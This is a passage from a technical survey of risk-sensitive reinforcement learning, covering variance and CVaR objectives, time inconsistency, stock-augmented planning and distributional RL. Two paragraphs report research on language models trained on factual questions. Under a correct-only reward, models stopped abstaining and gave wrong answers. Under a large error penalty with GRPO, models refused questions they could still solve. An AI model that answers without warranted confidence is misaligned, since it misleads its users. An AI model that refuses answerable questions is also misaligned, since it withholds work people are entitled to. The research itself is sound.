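A variance penalty gives the agent a different reason to copy a rival when the reward is the gap between their scores. Luck that affects both scores equally leaves the gap unchanged, so it adds nothing to the penalty. For example, if the rival's strategy has a standard deviation of 3, the agent can copy it exactly, which makes the gap 0 every time, or use an independent strategy with the same standard deviation and a mean 1 point higher. The gap then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 18. With λ = 0.1, the penalized value is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, compared with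 0 for copying, so the agent copies the worse strategy. If the penalty applied to the variance of the agent's own score, which is 9 under either strategy, the agent would choose the better one.

A relative score can also hide a gamble when the agent copies its rival. If the rival follows the reckless policy and the agent's score always matches the rival's, both score −100 together 45% of the time. The gap between their scores is still always 0, so no risk measure applied to the gap reflects these losses.

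Huang and Sun (2023), in *Partial Information in a Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection Game*, find this kind of herding among investors who trade the same stock. Each investor maximizes a mean-variance objective for their own wealth minus a fraction of the group's average wealth. The objective rewards lower variance in this difference, which encourages investors to move with the group, so when everyone's wealth falls at once, it tends to fall further. In the paper's simulations, the effect is negligible when investors know the stock's expected return but large when they have to infer it from prices, because they can then all make the same mistake.

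*Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria* (2017) helps explain why investors copy their rivals. An investor with exponential utility who is judged against rivals behaves like someone who owes a debt that grows with the rivals' wealth, so the natural hedge is to hold the same assets. But very risk-tolerant investors who care strongly about competition may bet against their rivals instead.

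Competition can also change how a benchmark should treat noise. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) analyses how a designer should weight the items in a benchmark that tests AI laboratories' models. If a laboratory's payoff rises in proportion to its score, the best weights depend on the laboratory's risk aversion. If two laboratories compete for first place, another coefficient replaces risk aversion in the formula for the weights. This coefficient can be negative, and noise can then count in an item's favour.

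### Restoring the score without risk aversion

In the pass-mark example, the designer doesn't need a risk measure, because the sure 6 also has the higher mean score. Risk aversion matters if the gamble has the higher mean. If the gamble scored 10 with probability 0.7, its mean would be 7 and a risk-neutral agent would take it, while an agent maximising CVaR at any level below 75% would choose the sure 6. A designer could reasonably prefer either the higher average or the more reliable score.

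Restoring only part of the score can leave some incentive to gamble. McMillen tested this in simulations of Capture the Flag, a team game with a time limit. Under the plain win/tie/loss reward, the team gambled as the soccer model predicts. In 3,000 games against a defensive opponent, it won 935 and lost 775, although it scored 0.51 points per game and conceded 0.76. Its average margin was 1.04 points in wins and 2.22 in losses.

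McMillen then calculated the best policies for a reward that also depends on the winning margin. A one-point win gives a reward of k, each further point of the margin adds 1, and any loss gives −k. With k = 1, the team no longer defends a lead. Against a balanced opponent, its average winning margin rises from 1.34 to 1.76, but its chance of winning minus its chance of losing falls from 0.131 to 0.022. With k = 10, both figures are almost the same as under the plain reward. Every loss still gives the same reward whatever its margin, so none of these rewards discourages the team from risking a heavy defeat.

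Restoring the whole score can create a new incentive to overreach. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a Go program to maximize its points margin on a 9 × 9 board. After 1.4 million games against itself, it had stopped improving and was weaker than a similar program trained to win. It lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, despite holding a clear advantage several times. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried to extend its margin when it could have settled for a narrow victory, and lost as a result.

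*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* had predicted this weakness, because a small chance of a huge win can raise the average margin more than a likely win by half a point. Suppose one move wins by 0.5 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses by 0.5, while another wins by 20.5 with probability 0.3 and otherwise loses by 5.5. The second has the better mean margin (2.3 against 0.4), but CVaR at 50% would favour the first (0.3 against −5.5), so risk aversion about the score would help the program win here. Pasqualini and colleagues didn't train a risk-averse version. The weak play may also have come from unstable training, since a single point can change the winner.

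Language models show similar effects when a wrong answer earns the same reward as admitting ignorance. *KARL* trained a model on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy improved, but the model stopped abstaining and so gave many wrong answers. *TruthRL* (2025) uses the three-level reward from the last section, under which abstaining earns more than a wrong answer.

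A larger penalty for errors should make a model more cautious, but the training method can cancel this effect. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4.5 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model that maximizes this reward should answer only if it is at least 82% likely to be correct. But GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If only one of 16 samples gives an answer and the rest abstain, that answer gets a weight of 3.87 if correct and −3.87 if wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. When answers are this rare, training therefore encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be correct.

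The penalty can also make a model refuse too much. Che and colleagues prove that this can happen when answering every question loses points on average and the model uses shared parameters to decide which questions to answer. As answers become rarer, both the reward and the penalty for moving away from the original model have less effect on that decision. Within ten training steps, models in their experiments stopped answering questions that they could still solve. The proposed remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, rewarding both correct answers and accurate confidence. The designer applies the 82% threshold only when the model is in use.

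### Direct comparisons

Few studies have directly tested whether risk aversion curbs gambling. A full test would train agents on both thresholded and graded rewards, with and without risk aversion, and compare their underlying scores. McMillen and Pasqualini and colleagues varied the reward but didn't include a risk-averse agent.

*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) varies the risk measure instead. Its agents learn from a fixed dataset to guide a simulated four-legged robot through mazes where rewards are rare. In a maze with teleporters, an agent that used the mean of its estimated returns reached the goal 38% of the time. With CVaR the success rate was 54%, although results varied widely between the five training runs. The rate was 44% with the entropic measure and between 36% and 40% with three other ways of reweighting the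 returns. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to unreliable estimates, did better than all of these, so the gains may come from better learning rather than from a different attitude to risk. The comparison includes only success rates, so we can't tell whether any of the agents accepted worse failures to succeed more often.

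## Why do the usual planning methods fail for these objectives?

Most planning methods rely on a principle Richard Bellman stated in the 1950s, that whatever happens first, the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal for the situation that results. A planner can therefore work backward from the last step without revisiting any choice, as McMillen and Veloso's soccer planner did.

Backward planning works for the expected return because the overall mean is a weighted average of the means in each branch, so doing better after one outcome raises the overall mean whatever the agent does after the others. It doesn't always work for static objectives, which apply a risk measure once to the whole return. It still works for exponential utility without discounting, but not for variance or CVaR, because the best choice in one branch can depend on what happens in the others.

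### A preference that changes along the way

Suppose a fair coin flip first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 20. The agent then chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its objective is the 50% CVaR of the total reward.

Before the coin toss, the best plan is to gamble after a 0. The worst half of all outcomes are the ones that follow a 0, and they average 5 with the gamble and 4 with the sure payment. But if the agent receives 0 and then applies CVaR at 50% to what remains, the gamble is worth 0 and the sure payment 4, so it abandons the plan. Its choice changes because both results of the gamble were in the worst half of outcomes before the toss, but only the loss is in the worst half afterward.

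This reversal is called time inconsistency. An optimal plan can also include pointless costs. Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* gives an example in which an agent has an even chance of facing a large unavoidable cost. If that cost doesn't occur, the agent can choose to incur a smaller one for no benefit. Under CVaR at 50%, a plan that incurs the smaller cost ties with one that doesn't, because the outcomes without the large cost are outside the tail either way. Giving the mean a small weight in the objective breaks such ties.

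Variance links the branches differently, because the variance of the total is the average variance within the branches plus the variance between their means, which depends on all the branches together. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a coin toss that pays 0 or 1, after which the agent can take another 1 or nothing. If the variance must be zero, the best plan is to take the extra 1 after a 0 and refuse it after a 1, so the total is always 1. But an agent that has received 1 and considers only the remaining step would take the extra 1, since a sure payment has no variance.

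### Nested measures

One response is to switch to a nested measure, which applies the risk measure at every step, so backward planning works again.

Ruszczyński and Zhang define time consistency for two plans with the same immediate loss. If one plan is at least as good as the other from the next step on, whatever happens, it must also be at least as good now. For monotone measures that leave known amounts unchanged, this condition forces the nested form. The best policy then depends only on the current state and the time. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) uses nested measures because they are time-consistent, and at every step it also applies a second risk measure to the agent's uncertainty about the transition probabilities.

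In the coin example, an agent that optimizes nested CVaR at the 50% level always takes the sure 4. It never departs from its original plan, but the CVaR of its total reward is 4 instead of 5.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose an episode has a 10% chance of entering a bad branch, where there is a 10% chance of losing 100. The agent loses 100 in 1% of episodes, so the static CVaR at 10% is −10. Nested CVaR assigns the bad branch a value of −100, because the worst tenth of its outcomes are all losses. The worst tenth of first steps all lead to that branch, so the nested CVaR of the whole episode is also −100. The adversary from earlier sections can multiply the probability of a loss by 10 in total under the static measure, but by 10 at each step under the nested one. Over ten steps, nested CVaR at 10% can therefore treat a one-in-ten-billion sequence as certain.

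Muni and colleagues note that nested objectives often lead to overly conservative behaviour, but a nested measure can also be less conservative than a static one. In the earlier task with two steps that each succeed 80% of the time, the nested CVaR at 50% was 0.36, while the static value is 0.28. The static adversary can double the probability of every failure. The nested adversary doubles the chance of failing at the first step, so fewer episodes reach the second. A nested level of 10% therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed fraction of bad episodes, which makes the level hard to choose.

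### Adding the stock to the state

The other response keeps the static objective and gives the agent more information. The threshold formula expresses the CVaR of a policy as a maximum over η. Finding the best policy adds a second maximization, and the order of the two doesn't matter. A planner can therefore find the best policy for each fixed η and then choose the η that gives the best result.

For a fixed η, the agent needs to know how much reward it has collected, its stock. Bäuerle and Ott's method, published in 2011, tracks the difference between η and the stock, which works as a budget b. They write it for costs. For rewards, it has these steps:

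1. Choose η and set b = η.
2. After each reward r, replace b with b − r. With discounting, the new budget is (b − r)/γ, which restates what is left in the next step's units.
3. Work backward. After the last step, the shortfall is b if b is positive and 0 otherwise. At each earlier step, for every state and budget, choose the action with the smallest expected shortfall (multiplied by γ at each step if there is discounting).
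4. Take the expected shortfall from the starting state with budget η, divide it by α and subtract the result from η.
5. Repeat for other values of η and keep the policy with the highest result.

The table applies this to the coin example.

| η | Best choice after a 0 | Mean shortfall | η − mean shortfall/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sure 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | Either | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | Gamble | 2.25 | 4.5 |
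| 10 | Gamble | 2.5 | 5 |
| 24 | Gamble | 9.5 | 5 |
| 30 | Gamble | 15 | 0 |

The search over η has to cover the whole range. For any single policy, the last column would rise to one peak or plateau and then fall. But the best policy changes with η, so the column can level off and rise again, as it does here. A search that started at η = 6 and took small steps would find no improvement and stop at the sure 4.

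An agent that carries its budget forward also keeps to its plan. With η = 10, its budget after receiving 0 is still 10. The gamble leaves an average shortfall of 5 and the sure payment leaves 6, so the agent gambles as planned. Bäuerle and Ott offer this as a time-consistent interpretation of CVaR. The agent fixes η instead of α, then maximizes an ordinary expected utility that accounts for what it has already received.

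A policy that ignores the stock can do much worse. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* gives a seven-state, two-action example where every policy that ignores the past has a CVaR of 0.5 and one that uses it reaches 0.75. Muni and colleagues point out that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR search only among policies that depend only on the current state, so even perfect training could miss the best policy.

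### The risk-level shortcut and its error

The budget is continuous and has no obvious limits, and many researchers considered it impractical to track. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and co-authors proposed tracking the risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. A single run also seemed to give the best policy for every starting risk level.

The risk level changes within a branch because the adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. If it multiplies a branch's probability by m, it can multiply the probabilities of outcomes inside that branch by only a further 1/(αm), so the risk level there becomes αm. In the coin example, the adversary doubles the chance of a 0, so the level after a 0 rises from 50% to 100%. CVaR at 100% is the mean, so the agent should then gamble, as in the static plan.

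This calculation is exact for a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level. To find the best policy, Chow and co-authors first computed the best action for every state and risk level, then let the adversary choose its multipliers. The computed value can be too high because this order lets the agent respond to the adversary, whereas in the real problem the agent commits to a policy before the adversary responds.

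*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a small counterexample. The agent starts in one of two equally likely states, and its objective is CVaR at 50%. In the first state, it can take a safe action that pays 0 or a risky one that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise. In the second, it always gets 10. The safe policy has a CVaR of 0. The risky policy has a CVaR of −14, because its worst half consists of −50s (20% of all outcomes) and 10s (30%).

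The table shows the two policies' values for different adversary choices. The last column gives the better value in each row, which the shortcut uses.

| Adversary's probability of the first state | Safe | Risky | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The adversary picks the lowest value in each column. That value is 0 for the safe policy and −14 for the risky one, so the true optimum is 0. The lowest value in the last column is 4, but no policy can achieve it, because the agent would have to play safe when the adversary makes the first state unlikely and take the risk when the adversary makes it likely. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because the error comes from the order of the two optimizations.

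The shortcut can also select a bad policy. In another of Hau and colleagues' examples, it estimates a CVaR of 100 but chooses an action that yields 0, although a third action would have yielded 50. They show the loss can be arbitrarily large. Several later papers had relied on the method, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles and a 2021 paper by Rigter and co-authors on unknown environments.

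For entropic value at risk (EVaR), a similar method proposed in 2022 gives the wrong value even when there are no actions to choose between. In an example from Hau and colleagues, the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the risk level is 75%. The method gives 0.33, but the true EVaR is about 0.14. They derive a correct formula for evaluating a fixed policy, but using it to find the best policy runs into the same problem as CVaR. VaR avoids this problem because its decomposition divides the risk level among the branches by maximizing instead of minimizing. Choosing the policy is also a maximization, so the two steps can be done in either order, and tracking the risk level gives the best policy.

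Godbout and Durand (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the value computed for a policy that depends on the risk level is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also show that there may be no single policy of this kind that is optimal for every starting level. In Hau and colleagues' three-action example, an agent that starts at 25%, 50% or 75% can reach the same state with the same current level of 50%, yet need a different action there for each starting level. Godbout and Durand therefore advise training a separate policy for each target level. They still see practical appeal in a quantity that stays between 0 and 1, and leave open whether a correct version exists for a single starting level.

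### Back to standard reinforcement learning

Hau and colleagues' result doesn't affect methods that track the stock, and work from 2025 and 2026 has made these methods more practical. Muni and colleagues prove that, in their formulation, values stop changing once the budget is further from zero than the largest possible return, so a planner needs only a limited range of budgets. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, that range is −10 to 10.

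Once the budget is part of the state, the remaining problem has an ordinary expected-reward objective, so standard algorithms apply. Mead and colleagues' return capping and Moghimi and Ku's method for spectral measures both use this idea. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* applies the same reduction to optimized certainty equivalents in general.

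*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the reduction when the agent must also learn the reward function. For any estimate of the rewards and transitions, backward planning over states and budgets finds a policy with the best CVaR, and no randomized policy does better. Kim and Min's 2026 method instead estimates a tail value and a tail probability for each situation. Muni and colleagues object that this method needs two learned functions and works only for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

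The reduction requires the agent to know its running total of rewards after deployment. This is easy for a trading program, but harder for an agent whose rewards came from a human grader who is no longer present.

### How hard is exact planning?

Tracking the stock can still take a lot of computation because the number of possible totals can become very large. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy has at least a given mean and at most a given variance. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

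Their proof turns a number puzzle into a planning problem. Take the numbers 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. With probability one half, the episode ends at once with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent goes through the numbers in order and either adds or subtracts each one. The variance is zero only if this total is also 0, which requires dividing the numbers into two groups with equal sums. This is possible here because 6 + 9 = 3 + 5 + 7, but no fast general method is known for finding such a division in long lists of large numbers.

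The difficulty depends on the size of the numbers. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10, only 1,001 totals are possible after 100 steps, and a planner can consider them all. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give exact and approximate algorithms that are practical in such cases. But if the agent can accept or refuse each of 100 arbitrary amounts, there may be up to 2¹⁰⁰ totals.

Without access to the stock, the problem is hard even when every reward is −1, 0 or 1. In the proof, the agent can reach a state after receiving either 1 or −1 and then has to cancel that reward. If it remembers the first reward, it can pick the opposite one. If it sees only the state, it has to act the same way in both cases, and finding actions that work everywhere is as hard as 3-satisfiability, a standard logic problem. Access to the stock therefore makes better policies possible and can also make them easier to find.

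A variance limit can also make randomizing worthwhile. In another of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, the reward for one action has a mean and variance of 0, and the reward for the other has a mean and variance of 1. If the variance can be at most 0.5, an agent that doesn't randomize has to take the first action. An agent that takes the second action 29% of the time stays within the limit and gets an average reward of 0.29.

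*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes a new algorithm and states that no efficient approach existed for this kind of problem, which includes portfolio selection and inventory management. That claim is too strong for tasks with small whole-number rewards. The search over η also has a direct counterpart for the penalized objective, because a planner that tracks the stock can search over y, the guess at the mean return that block coordinate ascent also uses.

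### How many episodes does learning take?

A learning agent also has to see enough of the bad outcomes. If returns lie in a range of width R, estimating a policy's mean return to within ε takes on the order of R²/ε² episodes. Estimating its CVaR takes about 1/α times as many, or about 20 times as many at α = 0.05. Dividing every shortfall by α would alone multiply the number of episodes by 1/α², but when η is at the VaR, at most a fraction α of episodes fall short, which reduces the factor to 1/α. Some increase is unavoidable because rarer outcomes matter more as α falls.

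For exponential utility, the number of episodes needed to learn can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, each with a reward of at most 1, and β = −1. One option returns 19.7 for certain. The other returns 20, but may also have a chance of exp(−20), or about one in 485 million, of returning 0. The second option is better if that chance is absent, but if it is present, the option's entropic value falls from 20 to 19.31 and the first option is better. The agent can't tell which case it is in until it has tried the second option hundreds of millions of times, and in one of the two cases it will lose at least 0.3 per episode while it favours the wrong option. The accumulated loss, called regret, grows here roughly as exp(|β|H), where H is the number of steps. If |β|H is about 1 or less, this exponential factor is at most about 3 and causes little trouble.

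Nested measures can be just as demanding. In the example with the two 10% chances, the nested CVaR depends entirely on an outcome that occurs in 1% of episodes. With H such steps, the decisive outcome has probability αᴴ, so an agent that always starts from the beginning would need about 1/αᴴ episodes to see it once. A simulator that can start in any state removes this obstacle. Ruszczyński and Zhang's regret bound for nested measures also grows exponentially with the number of steps, but it is an upper bound, so a better algorithm or a tighter analysis might avoid that growth.

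## What can distributional reinforcement learning add, and where does it stop?

Distributional reinforcement learning trains an agent to predict the whole distribution of returns from each state and action, not just the average. From that distribution, the agent can calculate the variance, CVaR or any other law-invariant risk measure. The planning problems described in the last section remain, however, because finding the policy that scores best on a risk measure is much harder than measuring the risk of a given policy.

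### The distributional Bellman equation

Let G(s, a) be the random return after taking action a in state s. For a fixed policy, it has the same distribution as

R + γG(S′, A′),

where R is the next reward, S′ the next state and A′ the action that the policy takes there. To compute the distribution for one state and action, a planner takes the return distribution from each possible next state, multiplies every outcome by γ, adds the reward, and mixes the results according to the transition probabilities. Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos proved in 2017 that repeating this step turns any starting guess into the true distributions. Each repetition shrinks the error by at least a factor of γ, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between two distributions' quantiles at the same level.

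Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 and then leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. The return from X is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the return from Y is always 4, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Discounting these returns and adding the reward gives 1 or 10 through X and 4.6 through Y. The updated distribution is 1 with probability 25%, 4.6 with probability 50% and 10 with probability 25%.

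Storing the distribution exactly soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Agents therefore round the distribution after every update, usually in one of two ways. With fixed bins, the agent keeps a grid of returns and learns the probability of each. When an outcome falls between two grid points, the agent splits its probability between them so that the mean stays the same. With learned quantiles, the agent fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. The table uses a grid of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for the bins, and five quantiles that each stand for 20% of outcomes.

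| Representation | Stored distribution | Mean | CVaR at 10% | CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 (25%), 4.6 (50%), 10 (25%) | 5.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed bins | 0 (12.5%), 2 (12.5%), 4 (35%), 6 (15%), 10 (25%) | 5.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Five quantiles | 1, 4.6, 4.6, 4.6, 10 | 4.96 | 1 | 1.72 |

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities makes the same update from one observed transition at a time, moving its stored distribution slightly toward the result. It adjusts each quantile with the same unequal steps up and down that CVaR training uses for the threshold η.

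### Most of these agents still act on the mean

The standard distributional algorithms learn a distribution of returns, then choose the action with the highest average. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) notes that QR-DQN, a deep-learning agent that learns quantiles, works this way. Learning the distribution can still make training more stable and improve exploration. But the agent remains indifferent between a 5% chance of 1000 and a sure 50, however accurately it predicts both. Its predictions may not settle either, because it can keep switching between the two tied actions.

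A distributional agent learns no more about the underlying score than an ordinary agent if its reward only records whether the score reached a pass mark. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so its mean already determines its distribution.

### Evaluating a fixed policy

A planner can compute some risk measures without tracking the whole return distribution. For the variance, it can pass the mean and the mean square of the return backward together, as Sobel's method does. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows, for undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, which expected utilities a planner can compute exactly by passing back a few numbers. These utilities are built from powers of the return, exponentials of it, and products of the two. Researchers know of no small set of numbers that gives quantiles or CVaR exactly,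 so for these the planner has to carry an approximate distribution.

The rounding errors then add up. If each reward lies in a range of width Δ and the task has H steps, returns span at most HΔ. Rounding a distribution to N quantiles moves it by at most HΔ/(2N) in Wasserstein distance, so the total error after H steps is at most

H²Δ/(2N).

For CVaR, the bound is 1/α times as large, so halving α requires twice as many quantiles for the same guarantee. Doubling the length of a task requires four times as many.

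Marthe and colleagues tested this on a chain of 70 steps where the agent has no choices. Each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the exact distribution is easy to compute. With N = 1000, the error in the distribution was within about a factor of two of the theoretical limit. The errors in CVaR at 10% and 25% grew with the square of the horizon, as predicted, but were several times smaller than their bounds. The bound for CVaR at 10% is large, at 24.5 on totals that lie between 0 and 70, and guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would take 24,500 quantiles.

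### Why the full distribution doesn't help with planning

A planner could try to find the best policy by computing the return distribution of every action, choosing the action whose distribution has the best risk value, and passing that distribution back to the previous step. Marthe and colleagues analyse an idealized planner that does this without rounding. They prove that, in undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, the only continuous objectives it optimizes in every task are the mean, the exponential utilities, and objectives that rank distributions the same way as one of these. (An objective is continuous here if a small Wasserstein change in the distribution has a small effect on its value.) Howard and Matheson's 1972 method already handles these objectives while passing back only one number for each state.

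The proof depends on two properties that an objective must have for this planner to work. The first is independence, which means that if the objective ranks one distribution above another, mixing both with the same third distribution in the same proportions must not reverse the ranking. Independence is necessary because the planner chooses an action in one state without considering what happens in the others.

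CVaR lacks this property. In the last section's coin example, CVaR at 50% ranked a sure 4 above a gamble between 0 and 10, but mixing each with an even chance of a high total reversed the ranking. Quantiles also lack it, and they aren't continuous.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that any continuous objective with the independence property ranks distributions by some expected utility. The second property, translation, requires that adding the same sure amount to two distributions never reverses their ranking, because the planner chooses without knowing how much reward the agent has already collected. This rules out most utilities, including the square root, which makes an agent more willing to gamble as it collects more reward.

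What remains follows from a short calculation. Let φ(h) be the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0 or h under the utility f. Translation requires that an even chance of x or x + h be worth x + φ(h) for every x:

½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)).

Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h to 0 gives f″(x) = 4φ″(0)f′(x). The ratio f″/f′ is therefore constant, which is true only of linear and exponential functions. Discounting also rules out exponential functions, because γ rescales later returns.

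### Choosing the best CVaR at each step

At every step, many distributional agents choose the action whose remaining return has the best CVaR, a shortcut that the theorem gives reason to avoid. Dabney and co-authors proposed it in 2018, and Keramati and colleagues' optimistic agent also uses it. The shortcut resembles the nested objective, except that it passes back the chosen action's whole return distribution instead of a single number.

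*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) gives counterexamples for both the nested and the static objective, each using a gamble with up to two draws. Suppose the first draw pays 10 with probability 0.7. If it fails, a second draw pays 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise pays 0. These numbers are one choice that fits the paper's general argument. The gamble has a 9% chance of paying 0, so its static CVaR at 20% is 5.5.

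In the first example, the agent chooses at the start between this gamble and a sure 1. Under the shortcut, it takes the gamble because 5.5 is greater than 1. But the second draw fails more than 20% of the time, so its nested CVaR is 0. The worst 20% of first draws all lead to that second draw, so the gamble's nested CVaR is also 0, and the sure 1 is optimal under the nested objective.

In the second example, the agent's only choice comes after the first draw fails, when it can take a second draw or a sure 1. On its own, the second draw has a CVaR of 0, so the shortcut takes the 1, and the CVaR of the whole return is 1. Always taking the second draw is optimal and raises that CVaR to 5.5. The shortcut fails because it treats the worst 20% of outcomes after a failed draw as if they were the worst 20% of all episodes. Adding memory would not fix this, since the optimal policy doesn't depend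 on past rewards.

Lim and Malik also ran a task with three successive choices between a risky reward (mean 1, standard deviation 1) and a safer one (mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.4). When α is above about 0.63, the best fixed policy for the whole episode takes the risky reward every time, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. At the last choice, the shortcut considers only that reward and takes the safer one until α reaches about 0.83. In the Atari game Asterix, after 30 million training steps with α = 0.25, agents using the shortcut had both a worse CVaR and a worse mean than risk-neutral agents.

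To fix this, Lim and Malik start with an estimate of the VaR and update it as rewards arrive, much like the budget in Bäuerle and Ott's method. The agent then chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below that threshold. Unlike Bäuerle and Ott, they store one distribution for each state and action, not one for every threshold. This is enough when a unique best policy exists and depends only on the state. On an option-trading task with real prices of ten large US stocks, the method achieved a better CVaR than the shortcut, especially at small α.

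They leave open whether their learning rule converges. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) lists the missing proof among its main objections and proposes an alternative, Trajectory Q-Learning, which has a convergence result and also works with other risk measures.

Choosing actions by a distorted mean can still be useful for other purposes. Marthe and colleagues note that it sometimes leads to faster learning and a higher average return, perhaps because it changes how the agent explores. An agent that does well with this method has not necessarily optimized the risk measure used to distort the mean.

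### Adding the stock

Ávila Pires and colleagues combine distributional planning with the stock, a running record of past rewards. The designer chooses the starting stock. For a target of 60 points, for example, the stock starts at −60 and reaches 0 when the agent meets the target. The objective applies to the distribution of the starting stock plus the return.

The translation property is no longer necessary because the agent now knows what it has collected. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, two conditions are necessary and sufficient. The first is a form of independence, which requires that if one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every starting state and stock, it is also at least as good when the start is random. The second is that multiplying two returns by γ must not reverse their ranking. For discounted tasks that never end, the proof also requires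 the objective to change at most in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between return distributions. Whether this last condition is necessary remains open.

The table applies these results to several utilities of x, the starting stock plus the return. "Yes" means distributional planning with stock provably works.

| Utility of x | Use | Fixed length, no discount | Fixed length, discounted | Endless, discounted |
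|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Mean return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| x if negative, otherwise 0 | CVaR, with a search over starting stocks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minus the distance from 0 | Hitting an exact target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −x² | Hitting a target, squared error | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | Passing a mark | Yes | Yes | Can fail |
| Exponential | Entropic risk measure | Yes | Can fail | Can fail |

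Maximizing the probability that the total discounted reward exceeds a threshold can fail in tasks with no time limit. Suppose the threshold is 0, and at each step an agent can either collect a reward of 1 and finish or wait and get nothing. After n waits, discounting reduces the reward to γⁿ, which is still above 0, so waiting once more never appears to lower the agent's chance of exceeding the threshold. An agent that breaks ties by waiting will therefore wait forever and never collect the reward.

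CVaR appears in the table only through its threshold formula. Even with the stock, CVaR violates the independence condition when it is used directly as the rule for choosing actions.

Most of this comes from the stock rather than the distribution. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that, for essentially every "yes" in the table, a designer could instead give an ordinary agent the stock and a suitable reward. Without discounting, that reward is the change in utility at each step, and the changes add up to the final utility minus the starting utility. Muni and colleagues' shortfall penalty for CVaR is an example.

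The distribution makes a few additional objectives possible, such as accepting a policy only if it has no chance of a negative total. This objective is not an expected utility, so no reward of this kind can reproduce it, but distributional planning with stock can optimize it in undiscounted tasks of fixed length. A learned distribution also lets a designer evaluate the same policy under many objectives without retraining.

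### DηN in gridworlds and Pong

To test these ideas with neural networks, Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN. It adds the stock as an input to QR-DQN and chooses the action with the highest expected utility of the stock plus the predicted return. The designer can change a trained agent's goal by changing its starting stock.

In a 4 × 4 grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, trained agents aimed for eight different target returns between −8 and 7, with an average error of at most 0.15. In another grid, one trained agent optimized CVaR at different values of α. At small α, it went to a safe exit. As α increased, it more often went to an exit with a larger reward, past squares that gave a reward of −2 half the time.

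They also trained the agent to maximize the average of its best outcomes, which is CVaR for the upper tail. The safe paths in this grid return about 3. The riskiest path passes three squares that each give a reward of 1.5 or nothing, for an average return of about 2.2 and a maximum of about 4.5. When the objective covered only the best 10% of outcomes or less, the agent took the risky path and reached the maximum about one time in eight. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest this objective for scientific search, where one exceptional solution is valuable and users can discard the failures. In other settings it encourages gambling, which the agent learns as readily as caution.

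In the Atari game Pong, they asked for particular differences in points between the agent and its opponent, counted with discounting:

| Requested return | Average return achieved |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.23 |
| −1 | −1.03 |
| −2 | −2.06 |
| −4 | −3.97 |

They attribute the failure at 4 to a lack of training data with such high scores. The other results depended on stock editing, which replays each recorded sequence with different starting stocks so the agent learns what it should have done with other targets. They also cut episodes to 25 seconds. With γ = 0.997, a point scored after 25 seconds counts as 0.32 and one scored after a minute counts as 0.07, so late play has little effect on the objective. The Pong test shows impressive control of a return, but it doesn't test caution about rare losses.

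### Poorly estimated tails

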